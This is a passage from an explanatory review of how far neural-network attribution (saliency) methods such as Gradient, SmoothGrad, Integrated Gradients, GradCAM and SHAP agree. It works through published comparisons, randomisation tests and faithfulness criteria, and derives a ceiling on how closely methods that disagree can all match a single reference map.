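Nieradzik and colleagues concluded that both measures showed weak agreement. The correlations support this, since at r = 0.17 a straight-line formula could predict only about 3% of the variation in one map from the other. But "weak" is an odd description of a divergence of 0.05, which is close to the identical end of a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

Unrelated maps could have produced the published figure. Two maps of uniform random noise would score 0.148, about three times that figure, but attribution maps are often darker than uniform noise, which lowers the chance score. The expected score is about 0.047 if the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and about 0.05 if each map has a random 2.6% of its pixels at 1 and the rest at 0.

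A score of 0.05 limits how much the maps can differ. For a pixel with values x and y, JSD is at least (x − y)²/(2 ln 2), so an average of 0.05 means that the root-mean-square difference between the maps' values was at most about 0.26. This limit is loose, since two maps that each highlight a different 2.5% of the pixels would also meet it.

The JSD scores are consistent with either real agreement or no agreement, so the evidence for weak agreement comes only from the correlations. The JSD scores may still help show which pairs agree more than others, because Nieradzik and colleagues found that both measures ranked most of the methods similarly.

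The crop photographs had a slightly higher divergence, 0.06, which fits their lower correlation. The difference could also be due only to their maps being a little brighter.

### The same photographs, two networks

In November 2024, Nieradzik and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between attribution maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average was 0.48 for ResNet-50, an older network, and 0.22 for ConvNeXt-tiny, a small version of the design they had used before.

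A gap of 0.26 is too large to be sampling error. If scores vary between images as much as in the earlier example with 270 images, each average has a standard error of only about 0.007. Both averages cover the same photographs and probably the same methods. If so, the difference must come from the networks. But with only one network of each design, we can't tell whether ConvNeXt networks generally produce less agreement or this one was unusual.

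The ConvNeXt averages were low for wood (0.17), crops (0.10) and everyday photographs (0.22). Little can be concluded from the differences between them, because the earlier study compared five methods and the later one tested 16.

### Related methods agree most

In a much larger comparison, Arends and colleagues tested 12 methods on electrocardiograms. They trained 90 networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses such as atrial fibrillation, on about 871,000 recordings. All the networks were accurate, with an average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) above 0.95 for every diagnosis. AUROC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random recording with the diagnosis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

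Each map gives a value for every moment of an averaged heartbeat in eight electrocardiogram leads, which record the heart from different directions. The study produced more than 1.5 million of these maps.

The highest correlation, 0.96, was between GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. This is unsurprising because GradientSHAP essentially repeats the Integrated Gradients calculation with many baselines, and the smoothed version repeats it with many noisy copies of the recording. Both are baseline methods, a group that agreed closely except for DeepLiftSHAP, which had a correlation as low as 0.34.

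The plain gradient and SmoothGrad also agreed with each other. Methods from different families had uniformly low correlations.

The activation-based methods hardly agreed with each other. The only notable correlation was 0.37, between guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so even a method and one of its components can correlate only modestly.

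Arends and colleagues use these correlations to describe how similarly the methods work, not to judge which maps are correct.

Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, found a similar pattern in networks that diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. They trained 20 networks, five for each of four designs, and tested them on 148 photographs of the back of the eye.

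They compared the maps by region rather than pixel by pixel. They divided each photograph into seven regions: six sectors of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the background. In each map, they kept the pixels above 75% of the maximum value and calculated the share that fell in each region. This gave 1,036 shares per method and network, seven for each photograph. They used Spearman correlation to compare the shares of two methods.

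The table shows the results for five pairs. SmoothGrad Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad calculates how much they vary between the noisy copies.

| Pair | Lowest of 20 networks | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Gradient and SmoothGrad Squared | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Gradient and Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
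| Gradient and VarGrad | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad Squared | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

GradCAM and occlusion had low correlations with each other and with all the gradient methods. Sigut and colleagues left ScoreCAM and guided backpropagation out of this comparison. When they retrained networks with half the diagnoses changed, the maps from these two methods stayed too similar to the originals, with correlations up to about 0.75.

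Sigut and colleagues used 0.25 as a reference for low correlation. This was roughly the highest correlation they found between a method's maps for a trained network and its maps for a network with random weights. The median correlation between the gradient and SmoothGrad is far above 0.25, but most of the other medians are only moderately higher.

Even 0.25 may be too low a reference. If two methods usually highlight the side of the disc nearest the temple and rarely its lower nasal sector, their shares would correlate over the whole collection even if the maps never matched on what was distinctive in a particular photograph. Networks with random weights needn't produce this pattern, so the reference doesn't account for it, but a baseline that pairs maps from different photographs would.

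Unlike the two ImageNet networks, the four designs in the glaucoma study had similar results, which Sigut and colleagues combined. The results may be similar because all four designs are older than ConvNeXt, and because coarse regions can hide differences between pixels. Individual networks still varied, and the correlation between the gradient and Integrated Gradients was more than twice as high in one network as in another.

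### Agreement compared with other tests

Arends and colleagues ran three further experiments on their 12 methods, so we can see whether the methods that agree with each other also do well in other ways.

The first tested whether a method gives the same map for copies of a network trained from different random weights. For most methods, maps for the same diagnosis from different copies had an average correlation between 0.41 and 0.65. SmoothGrad was the most stable, at 0.82, and Guided GradCAM the least, at 0.29.

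(Arends and colleagues give an overall average of 0.52, but their averages for the individual diagnoses run from 0.54 to 0.62. An ordinary average of the diagnoses couldn't be lower than all of them, so the figures must come from different calculations.)

GradientSHAP and smoothed Integrated Gradients agreed at 0.96 on the same network, which is higher than any method's agreement with itself after retraining. For closely related methods, the choice between equally good networks can therefore matter more than the choice of method.

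Sigut and colleagues found even lower stability when they compared networks of the same design trained on different parts of their data. The median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25 for two of the designs, VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. The average correlation between networks of different designs was about 0.125. They warn against blaming the methods for the low stability, because a photograph may contain several signs of glaucoma and each network may have learned to use different ones.

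Arends and colleagues next ran the weight-randomisation test on a network that detects atrial fibrillation. The correlations with the original maps fell within the first three steps, along with the network's accuracy. For most methods, the correlations ended near zero. For the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, they fell more slowly, and some correlation remained even when every layer was random.

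Finally, in a test similar to Deletion, they replaced the most highly attributed 1% of values, then the next 1%, and so on up to 30%. The replacements came from a straight line between neighbouring values, with some random noise added. A lower AUROC is better in this test.

| Method used to choose the values | AUROC after replacing 30% |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | About 0.50 |
| Gradient, Gradient × Input, DeepLiftSHAP | About 0.65 |
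| Most other methods | About 0.75 |
| GradCAM | 0.92 |

No method did best on every test. Replacing the values that SmoothGrad highlighted reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while replacing those that GradCAM highlighted did little damage. SmoothGrad also did best on the retraining test, but it was one of the three methods that did worst when the weights were random.

A method's agreement with related methods did not reliably predict its result on this test. DeepLiftSHAP agreed less well than others in its group, yet replacing the values it highlighted did more damage than replacing those that Integrated Gradients or GradientSHAP highlighted. Discarding DeepLiftSHAP for its lower agreement would have meant losing one of the better methods on this test.

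### Two comparisons by eye

Researchers also compare maps without calculating an agreement score. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) studied networks that detect malaria parasites in blood cell images. They compared GradCAM with ScoreCAM, and Integrated Gradients with SHAP, by drawing maps of where each pair agreed and disagreed.

To find disagreement, the researchers scaled both maps to the range 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other, and marked the pixels where the absolute difference was more than one standard deviation above its average. To find agreement, they marked the pixels that were more than one standard deviation above average in both maps.

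GradCAM and ScoreCAM disagreed in large, connected areas. For the EfficientNet-B0 network, these areas were near the parasite's outer edge, and the two methods agreed at its centre. For ResNet-18, the disagreement was mainly inside the parasite. Integrated Gradients and SHAP agreed and disagreed at scattered pixels across the image.

These maps show where two methods differ but not how much. The threshold adapts to each pair, so some pixels will usually exceed it even if the two maps are almost identical. Unrelated maps will also appear to agree in places. If 16% of the pixels in each map are bright enough to count, as in normally distributed noise, about 2.5% of all pixels will count in both by chance.

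Kanamugire and Djoumessi report rank correlations between a method's map of a clean image and its map of the same image with added noise or blur. The correlations were above 0.9 for mild damage and fell as the damage became more severe. They measure the stability of a single method, so we can't compare them with the agreement scores of other studies.

Ahmad, Lashari and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification*. Their small network sorts 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothes into ten classes. It uses attention, which calculates how much each region of a picture draws on every other region. For a pair of trousers, the attention maps, Integrated Gradients and LIME all highlighted a vertical band down the middle. The researchers take this agreement as evidence that the network relies on the central seam.

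The example is weaker evidence than it looks. The trousers form a vertical shape in the middle of a black picture, so any map that followed the clothing would show a similar band. Integrated Gradients also started from a black baseline, so it had to give the black background zero attribution.

The similarity between Ahmad and colleagues' attention map and a second map, called attention rollout, follows from the formulas, though they also treat it as a form of cross-method validation. The network divides the picture into 49 regions and calculates a 49-by-49 table of attention values, in which every row adds up to 1. The average of a column is the attention that region receives. Rollout adds 1 to each cell on the diagonal, to represent information that bypasses the attention step, then divides every row by its new total, 2.

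Each column average therefore becomes half its old value plus 1/98. Because one map is an increasing linear function of the other, their Pearson correlation is exactly 1 for every picture, whatever the network has learned.

### Larger features, higher scores

Method family is the best guide to which pairs will agree, but a pair's score can vary widely with the network and the size of the features compared. On ResNet-18, Krishna and colleagues (2022) found a score of 0.90 for LIME and KernelSHAP on image segments, and 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on pixels. For LIME and KernelSHAP, 92% of the most important segments matched in both identity and sign. The difference between the two scores could come from either the methods or the size of the features.

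Krishna and colleagues also tested gradient methods on their seven-feature data set about criminal defendants, where the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Pairs that mixed these two groups, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, disagreed strongly. The score of 0.001 on pixels may therefore be partly due to the choice of pair. But other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed on pixels, which is harder to explain by these groups alone.

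They found more disagreement on a set of loan applications with 20 features than on the defendant data, which had seven. Part of this difference is due to chance, because on the overlap measure that requires matching positions, random rankings would average about 0.14 with seven features but only 0.05 with 20. On news sentences, where each word is a feature, most pairs scored below 0.1 on this measure.

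The plain gradient and SmoothGrad appear in several of these studies, so we can follow one pair from small features to large ones.

| Study | Features | Agreement between the gradient and SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Nieradzik and colleagues, wood | Pixels | Pearson r below about 0.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues, photographs | Pixels | Low rank correlation |
| Sigut and colleagues, glaucoma | Seven regions of an image | Median rank correlation of 0.94 |
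| Krishna and colleagues, defendants | Seven facts about a person | Strong on all measures |

The studies also used different networks, data and measures, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the earlier calculation in which averaging two speckled maps over blocks of pixels greatly raised their correlation.

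## What does low agreement show?

Low agreement shows that attribution methods are not interchangeable. If a single reference map exists, the methods can't all be close to it. Low agreement doesn't show which methods are wrong, and possibly none are, because two methods can measure different things about the same prediction.

### The methods can't all be nearly right

Suppose a reference map exists, and we want to know how closely m methods match it on average. We can find an upper limit without knowing the map. The limit is a derivation, not a published result, and it follows from the variance of the average map in three steps:

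1. Standardise the reference map and every method's map to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each method's correlation with the reference is then the covariance between the two maps.
2. The average of these covariances equals the covariance between the reference map and the average of the methods' maps.
3. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The reference map has a standard deviation of 1, and the average map has a variance of (1 + (m − 1) r̄)/m, where r̄ is the methods' average correlation with each other.

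This gives:

Average correlation with the reference ≤ √((1 + (m − 1) r̄)/m)

For the wood images, with five methods and an r̄ of 0.17, the ceiling is √0.336, or about 0.58. The table shows the ceiling for other cases, including the published averages of 0.10 for crops and 0.48 for ResNet-50.

| Average correlation between methods | Ceiling for 2 methods | 5 methods | 16 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
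| 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The ceiling holds for a single image and for averages over many images, because the average of several numbers' square roots is never more than the square root of the numbers' average.

Two maps can both reach the ceiling. For example, the four-pixel maps X = (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and Y = (0.5, 1, 0, 0) have a correlation of 0.64, so their ceiling is 0.90. Both maps correlate with the reference map (1, 1, 0, 0) at exactly the ceiling value.

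As the number of methods grows, the ceiling approaches √r̄, which is about 0.41 when r̄ is 0.17. Psychologists use a similar square root to judge how accurate a measurement can be. In classical test theory, the square root of the reliability of a set of ratings is their correlation with the true ratings. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, estimated this reliability for 25 people's average ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They split the raters into two groups 20 times, correlated the groups' averages and used the correlations to estimate the reliability for the full group. Classical test theory assumes the raters' errors are unrelated, whereas the ceiling for attribution maps holds whatever the errors look like.

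The ceiling also applies to pairs of methods. On the wood images, GradCAM and ScoreCAM had the highest correlation of any pair, just over 0.4, so their average correlation with the reference can't exceed about 0.84. Every other pair has a lower ceiling, so at most one of the five methods could reach a correlation of 0.9 with the reference.

The agreement matrix doesn't show which map, if any, matches the reference. Suppose all ten pairs of methods correlate at exactly 0.17. That matrix is consistent with at least three different references. If the reference is the average of the five maps, each method correlates with it at 0.58. If the reference is GradCAM's map, GradCAM scores 1 and the other four score 0.17, for an average of 0.34. If the reference resembles none of the maps, all five could score 0.

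### Is there only one reference map?

The ceiling depends on the premise that one correct map exists, and some researchers reject that premise. The debate began with text classifiers, whose features are words rather than pixels. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that a network's attention weights do not explain its predictions, partly because the weights correlated poorly with other attribution methods. Other researchers then modified the attention mechanism and presented higher agreement as evidence that its weights had become more faithful.

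In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and advise against it. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, attention and two approximations of Shapley values. (DeepLIFT compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a baseline input.) They applied these methods to 500 texts from each of five data sets, using a BiLSTM (an older network design that reads a text in both directions) and DistilBERT (a small transformer).

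Kendall's τ measures agreement between two methods as the share of word pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Excluding attention and pairs of methods that share most of their algorithm, the average τ was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Ignoring ties, the methods ordered about 71% of word pairs the same way for the BiLSTM but only 55% for DistilBERT, where chance would give 50%. On one collection of film reviews, the τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT was the more accurate network on all five data sets, so low agreement wasn't a sign of a poor classifier.

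If there were one ideal ranking of the words, at most one method could be close to it for DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues prefer to give up that idea. They argue that a ranking compresses a network's behaviour into a single list, and that several lists may be equally faithful. For example, a network might classify "the man is asleep" as contradicting "the man is running" because of the words "asleep" and "running". Neither word contradicts anything without the other, so it's unclear which should rank higher. If one method puts "asleep" first and another puts "running" first, this counts as disagreement under rank correlation.

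This is a good reason to doubt that there is always one correct ranking, but the measurements don't confirm that doubt. We would expect low correlations if several rankings were faithful, but also if most of the methods were bad at explaining transformers. Telling these possibilities apart would require testing the faithfulness of each ranking, which Neely and colleagues recommend doing instead of measuring agreement.

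Kendall's τ may also have exaggerated the disagreement. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) argues that rank correlations are too sensitive to small differences in importance and recommends Pearson correlation, which gave higher scores. Like Spearman correlation, τ gives the order of two unimportant words as much weight as the order of two important ones. This can't explain the low scores on the wood images, which were Pearson correlations.

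*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also found that no two of the methods it tested correlated strongly on a transformer, but it recommends only that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations.

### Two faithfulness tests can prefer different maps

Faithfulness tests do not necessarily restore a single reference map. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three published tests can each reverse the verdict of the others on the same pair of explanations. Two of these tests evaluate a selected set of features:

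- Sufficiency keeps only the selected features and measures how far the class probability falls. A small fall is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the selected features and measures how far the probability falls. A large fall is better.

A hypothetical bird classifier adds 0.4 to the probability of "bird" if it detects a beak or a tail, and another 0.5 if it detects both a branch and leaves. A photograph contains all four, so the probability is 0.9. One explanation selects the beak and another selects the branch.

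| Selected feature | Probability with only this feature | Probability without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Branch | 0 | 0.4 |

The beak scores higher on sufficiency because it supports the prediction on its own, while the branch has no effect without the leaves. The branch scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the probability, while the network can use the tail if the beak is missing. So even though we know everything about this network, we can't say whether its reference map should be brighter at the beak or the branch.

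Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An evaluator must choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the network would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. They argue that the purpose of the explanation should guide these choices. In the United States, for example, a lender that rejects an application must state its principal reasons, and the law rules out some ways of evaluating those reasons. They examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the choices in it and left others open.

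If they are right, each precise question has its own reference map, and the ceiling applies to each map separately. With an average correlation of 0.17, the five methods can't all be nearly right about the same question, though each could be right about a different one.

### Correct answers that disagree

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) argues that much of the observed disagreement arises in this way. It divides attribution methods into four groups by what each method measures. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Gradient × Input measures a feature's contribution relative to a fixed reference, usually zero. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT measure the contribution relative to a user-chosen baseline, and Shapley-based methods measure it relative to the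 average prediction.

We can see the difference in a linear model, where we know exactly how the score is computed. Suppose an image has four pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the model's score is 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄. The table shows three sets of attributions for one image. The last column uses Integrated Gradients with a mid-grey baseline of 0.5.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients from grey |
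|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The gradient correctly measures how fast the score would rise if we brightened each pixel. Gradient × Input correctly measures how much each pixel adds to the score compared with a black one, and its values add up to the image's score of 3.2. The last column correctly compares each pixel with a grey one. Its values add up to −1.8, which is the image's score minus the 5.0 that a completely grey image would score.

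Pixel 1 has the highest gradient because the model gives it the most weight. It lowers the score compared with grey because it is dark.

The correlation is exactly 0 between the gradient and Gradient × Input, 0.34 between Gradient × Input and the last column, and −0.94 between the gradient and the last column. The consistency value for the three methods is therefore −0.20, although none of them is wrong. Someone who saw only this value might conclude that the maps were useless.

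Koenen and Wright tested attribution methods on artificial data in which they knew the effect of every feature. In one experiment, they trained 200 small networks and calculated, for each feature, the correlation between its attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test cases. Correlations were consistently high for Shapley-based methods and for Integrated Gradients with the average input as the baseline. For the gradient and SmoothGrad, correlations for continuous features varied widely around zero, which is about what guessing would give.

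In another experiment, each method had to identify which ten of 20 features affected the outcome. The plain gradient did this almost perfectly when the effects were linear, while several methods that had done well in the first experiment did worse. The gradient is therefore a good guide to whether the model uses a feature, even though it is unreliable for measuring how much that feature contributed in a particular case.

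Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement comes mainly from different baselines, and that most methods outside the gradient group agree if researchers standardise the data. However, they correlated each feature's attributions over many cases, while comparing maps means correlating pixels within one image. In the linear model, a pixel's attributions from the black and grey baselines always differ by the same amount, so they correlate perfectly over many images. Across the pixels of the one image in the table, the correlation is 0.34. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that feature rankings within a case can still disagree.

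Their results also come from tables of unrelated features and small, fully connected networks, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other and image classifiers combine them in complicated ways. Different baselines surely contribute to the low correlations between attribution maps for images, but we don't know how much.

Krishna and colleagues found that, on data about defendants and loan applicants, attribution methods disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on logistic regression, a much simpler model. They suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so the methods make different errors. But disagreement could also increase with complexity even if every method correctly measured what it is meant to measure. For example, Integrated Gradients from a black baseline and Gradient × Input give identical results in a linear model and differ only when the model's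 response is nonlinear.

### A check before calling disagreement substantive

Sarpong and Commey describe attribution methods by five choices, which their users often don't notice.

| Choice | What it decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model's output is when some features are absent | KernelSHAP can fill hidden pixels with fixed values or with values that are likely given the visible pixels |
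| Reference | What the input is compared with | A black or blurred image in Integrated Gradients |
| Path | How to get from the reference to the input | A straight line in Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs to test | The random masks in LIME |
| Conservation rule | How to divide a quantity as it passes back through the network | The rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the units of each layer |

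One proposed principle is that disagreement between attribution maps is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, it reflects differences in those choices. A four-step check applies this principle.

1. Make sure both methods explain the same output and use the same features. Some software explains the raw class score and some the probability. Suppose a network distinguishes only cats from dogs, and fur raises both raw scores equally. A map for the raw "cat" score highlights the fur, but a map for the probability of "cat" doesn't, because the two increases cancel out. The features also differ if one method scores pixels and the other scores image segments or the coarse cells of a GradCAM map.
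2. Compare the value functions and baselines. According to Sarpong and Commey, Sturmfels and colleagues showed that Integrated Gradients can disagree with itself about the sign of most features when the baseline changes from zero to the average input.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing its result with one from a larger number of samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still disagree and the first three steps have revealed no mismatch.

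The third step matters most for methods that use random samples, such as LIME and KernelSHAP. Suppose half the variance in a LIME map from 1,000 masks is sampling noise. Two runs would correlate at only 0.5. Using 4,000 masks would cut the noise variance to a quarter and raise the correlation to 0.8.

We can use such reruns to estimate how much agreement to expect. Re Depaolini and Hasson calculated the highest correlation they could expect between human ratings and a network's predictions as the square root of the product of their two reliabilities. If two runs of LIME correlate at 0.5 and two runs of SmoothGrad at 0.8, the corresponding limit for LIME and SmoothGrad is √0.4, or about 0.63. A correlation of 0.3 between them would then be nearly half of that limit.

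The disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found is unlikely to be due to too few samples. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or used far more than earlier work recommended.

The plain gradient gives the same map each time, speckle included, so rerunning it doesn't help. Instead, we can add a little noise to the image and see how much the map changes. If the gradient maps of two nearly identical images correlate at 0.2, that instability is enough to explain a low correlation with GradCAM.

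Most of the pairs that Nieradzik and colleagues compared on the wood images would not pass the check. GradCAM assigns values to coarse cells and the gradient assigns them to pixels, and neither compares the image with an explicit baseline as Integrated Gradients does. Low scores between these two families therefore can't establish a substantive disagreement. The correlation of less than 0.4 between the gradient and SmoothGrad is easier to interpret, because SmoothGrad differs only in averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image. It suggests that the gradient changes a lot when an image changes slightly.

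However, the principle behind the check seems too strict. Two methods that shared every choice would be nearly the same method, so the principle would leave almost nothing to compare. We can also learn about the model from disagreement because the methods differ, provided we know how they differ. In the earlier one-input example, Gradient × Input gave 0.034 and Integrated Gradients gave 0.993, both relative to zero. These values would be equal if the model were linear, so we can infer from the gap that its response has flattened out, even without knowing its formula.

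### Why low agreement still matters

A user who replaces one method with another will get a different map, even if each method answers its own question correctly. Neely and colleagues accept this as a reason to measure agreement. They think a low score means that we can't assume the methods are interchangeable, not that the methods are wrong.

Grad-SHAP, which builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, both approximate Shapley values, and people often call either one "SHAP". In the paper's own results, the average τ between them was only 0.28. Reporting "SHAP values" without naming the version therefore omits a detail that could change a study's conclusions.

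Many users have no good way of choosing between attribution methods that disagree. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. When agreement is low, an arbitrary choice of method determines which features users believe the model used.

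How much low agreement matters depends on what the maps are for. Two gradient maps can have a low pixel-wise score even if they share a pattern beneath unrelated speckle. The low score means that someone choosing which pixels to alter can't substitute one map for the other, but someone who only wants to know whether the network relied on the bird or the sky may get the same answer from both.

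## What does high agreement show?

High agreement shows that attribution methods are nearly interchangeable, but not that their maps are right. Low agreement limits how closely a group of methods can match a reference map, but high agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum match. If five methods return identical maps, their consistency value is 1, but their correlation with the reference map could be anything from −1 to 1.

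High agreement means that the methods are about equally right or wrong. If two standardised maps correlate at r, the difference between them has a variance of 2 − 2r, so their correlations with any reference map can differ by at most √(2 − 2r). At r = 0.96, the highest value in the electrocardiogram study, that limit is about 0.28.

Agreement with a map that we have already checked is more informative. If map A correlates with the reference at a, and map B correlates with A at r, then B's correlation with the reference is at least:

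ar − √((1 − a²)(1 − r²))

This minimum is 0.62 when a and r are both 0.9, but −0.02 when both are 0.7. In the second case, B may be uncorrelated with the reference even though it resembles a fairly good map. Usually nobody has checked any of the maps, so we have to ask why they agree.

### Methods that share their mathematics

Two methods with different names can perform the same calculation. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) proves that five methods give identical attributions in a linear model if their baseline is zero. The five are Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, single-pixel occlusion and ε-LRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

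Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients can also coincide in a deep network. Many image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. Suppose such a network has no biases, the constants that a unit normally adds to its input. Dimming every pixel by the same factor then shrinks the input to every unit by that factor, so the same units stay active and the gradient is constant along the path from a black image to the real one. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along this path and Gradient × Input uses its value at the real image, so the two maps are identical.

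Biases break this equality. For example, suppose a model computes the score ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + x₂ from an image whose two pixels have values 1 and 0.75. Gradient × Input returns (1, 0.75). Integrated Gradients returns (0.5, 0.75) because the ReLU is active for only half of the path from a black image to this one. The two methods therefore disagree about which pixel is more important.

Related methods can produce very similar maps even though trained networks usually have biases. Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, except in networks that multiply features together. On one shallow network that classified film reviews, all five methods were practically equivalent because the network behaved almost linearly. High agreement can therefore indicate that a network's response is simple.

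Sarpong and Commey point out that such equivalences are visible only in the formulas, not from comparing heatmaps. If a study of a ReLU network includes both Gradient × Input and ε-LRP, those two methods will have a correlation of about 1 whatever images are used.

### Maps that show the image

All attribution methods receive the same image, and some partly reproduce it in their maps. Adebayo and colleagues considered a linear model with random weights. Its gradient map is white noise, but its Integrated Gradients map is a noisy version of the input image, because the method multiplies the weights by the pixel values. Multiplying by the input often makes maps look sharper, but Ancona and colleagues note that it is unclear how much of this sharpness comes from the image itself.

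Adebayo and colleagues also ran a data-randomisation test. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared each method's maps for these networks with its maps for networks trained on the correct labels.

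Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, many attributions changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. The maps from these two methods would also agree about the digit's shape, even though the network had learned nothing useful about digits.

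Methods that don't multiply by the input can still respond to edges. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes how the maps of a bird photograph change as a network's weights become random. The SmoothGrad map comes to show noisy edges rather than pure noise, and the Gradient × Input map shows the bird's outline throughout. These maps could agree about the outline even if the network couldn't recognise birds.

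Smooth maps can correlate strongly with even less in common. Suppose two methods each produce a bell-shaped blob near the centre of a 224 by 224 image. If each blob has a standard deviation of 40 pixels and their centres are 20 pixels apart, the maps correlate at about 0.90. Yet both maps highlight the wrong region if the classifier recognises boats by the water along the bottom of the image.

### Does the map depend on the network?

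The weight-randomisation test by Adebayo and colleagues checks whether a method's maps depend on what the network has learned. They randomised the weights cumulatively, from the output layer down to the first, and also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others intact.

If a method explains what a network has learned, its maps should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, whichever layers were random. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values at every ReLU unit on the way back to the image. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Nie and colleagues had found theoretical reasons to think that it partly reconstructs the input image. Guided GradCAM has the same problem because it uses guided backpropagation maps.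 Two methods of this kind could agree on every image even if their maps reflected nothing about the network's training.

A method can pass the test without being right. Even one that returned fresh random noise each time would pass easily, which is one reason Binder and colleagues object that the test favours noisy methods. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* accordingly treats the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest methods should meet. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, the maps for the paper's own image classifier changed a lot after randomisation. This shows only that the maps depend on the weights, but the paper takes it to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees.

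Failing the test is more informative, but it isn't conclusive either. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that a map that doesn't depend on the weights may still describe the network's architecture, which affects the output even before training. Results also vary between studies. The plain gradient passed the test in Adebayo and colleagues' study, but in the electrocardiogram study by Arends and colleagues, some correlation remained after every layer was randomized. The two studies used different networks, and Arends and colleagues smoothed their maps first, which may have preserved some of the similarity.

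The same idea provides a stricter baseline for agreement between methods. For the same photograph, we can compute method A's map on the trained network and method B's map on a randomised copy. Suppose the maps correlate at 0.60 when both methods are applied to the trained network, and at 0.45 when B is applied to the randomised copy. Then three quarters of the correlation remains even when the maps don't depend on the same learned weights. A baseline that pairs maps of different photographs would miss this, because the photographs have edges in different places.

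### Does the map depend on the class?

A map may depend on the network but hardly change with the class it is supposed to explain. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured this for six class activation methods on four networks. They sampled 1,000 ImageNet photographs per network and kept those it classified correctly. For each photograph, they computed one map for each of the network's two highest-ranked classes, then measured how many of the brightest 5% of pixels the two maps shared.

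Two random selections of 5% of an image's pixels would overlap by 5% on average. Williamson and colleagues used a far more lenient threshold, testing whether the median overlap was below 50%. The table lists the methods that met it.

| Network | Methods with a median overlap significantly below 50% |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ScoreCAM, CASE |
| VGG-19 | GradCAM++, CASE |
| ConvNeXt-Large | GradCAM++, LayerCAM, ScoreCAM, CASE |
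| DenseNet-201, last convolutional layer | All six |
| DenseNet-201, final normalisation layer | ScoreCAM, CASE |

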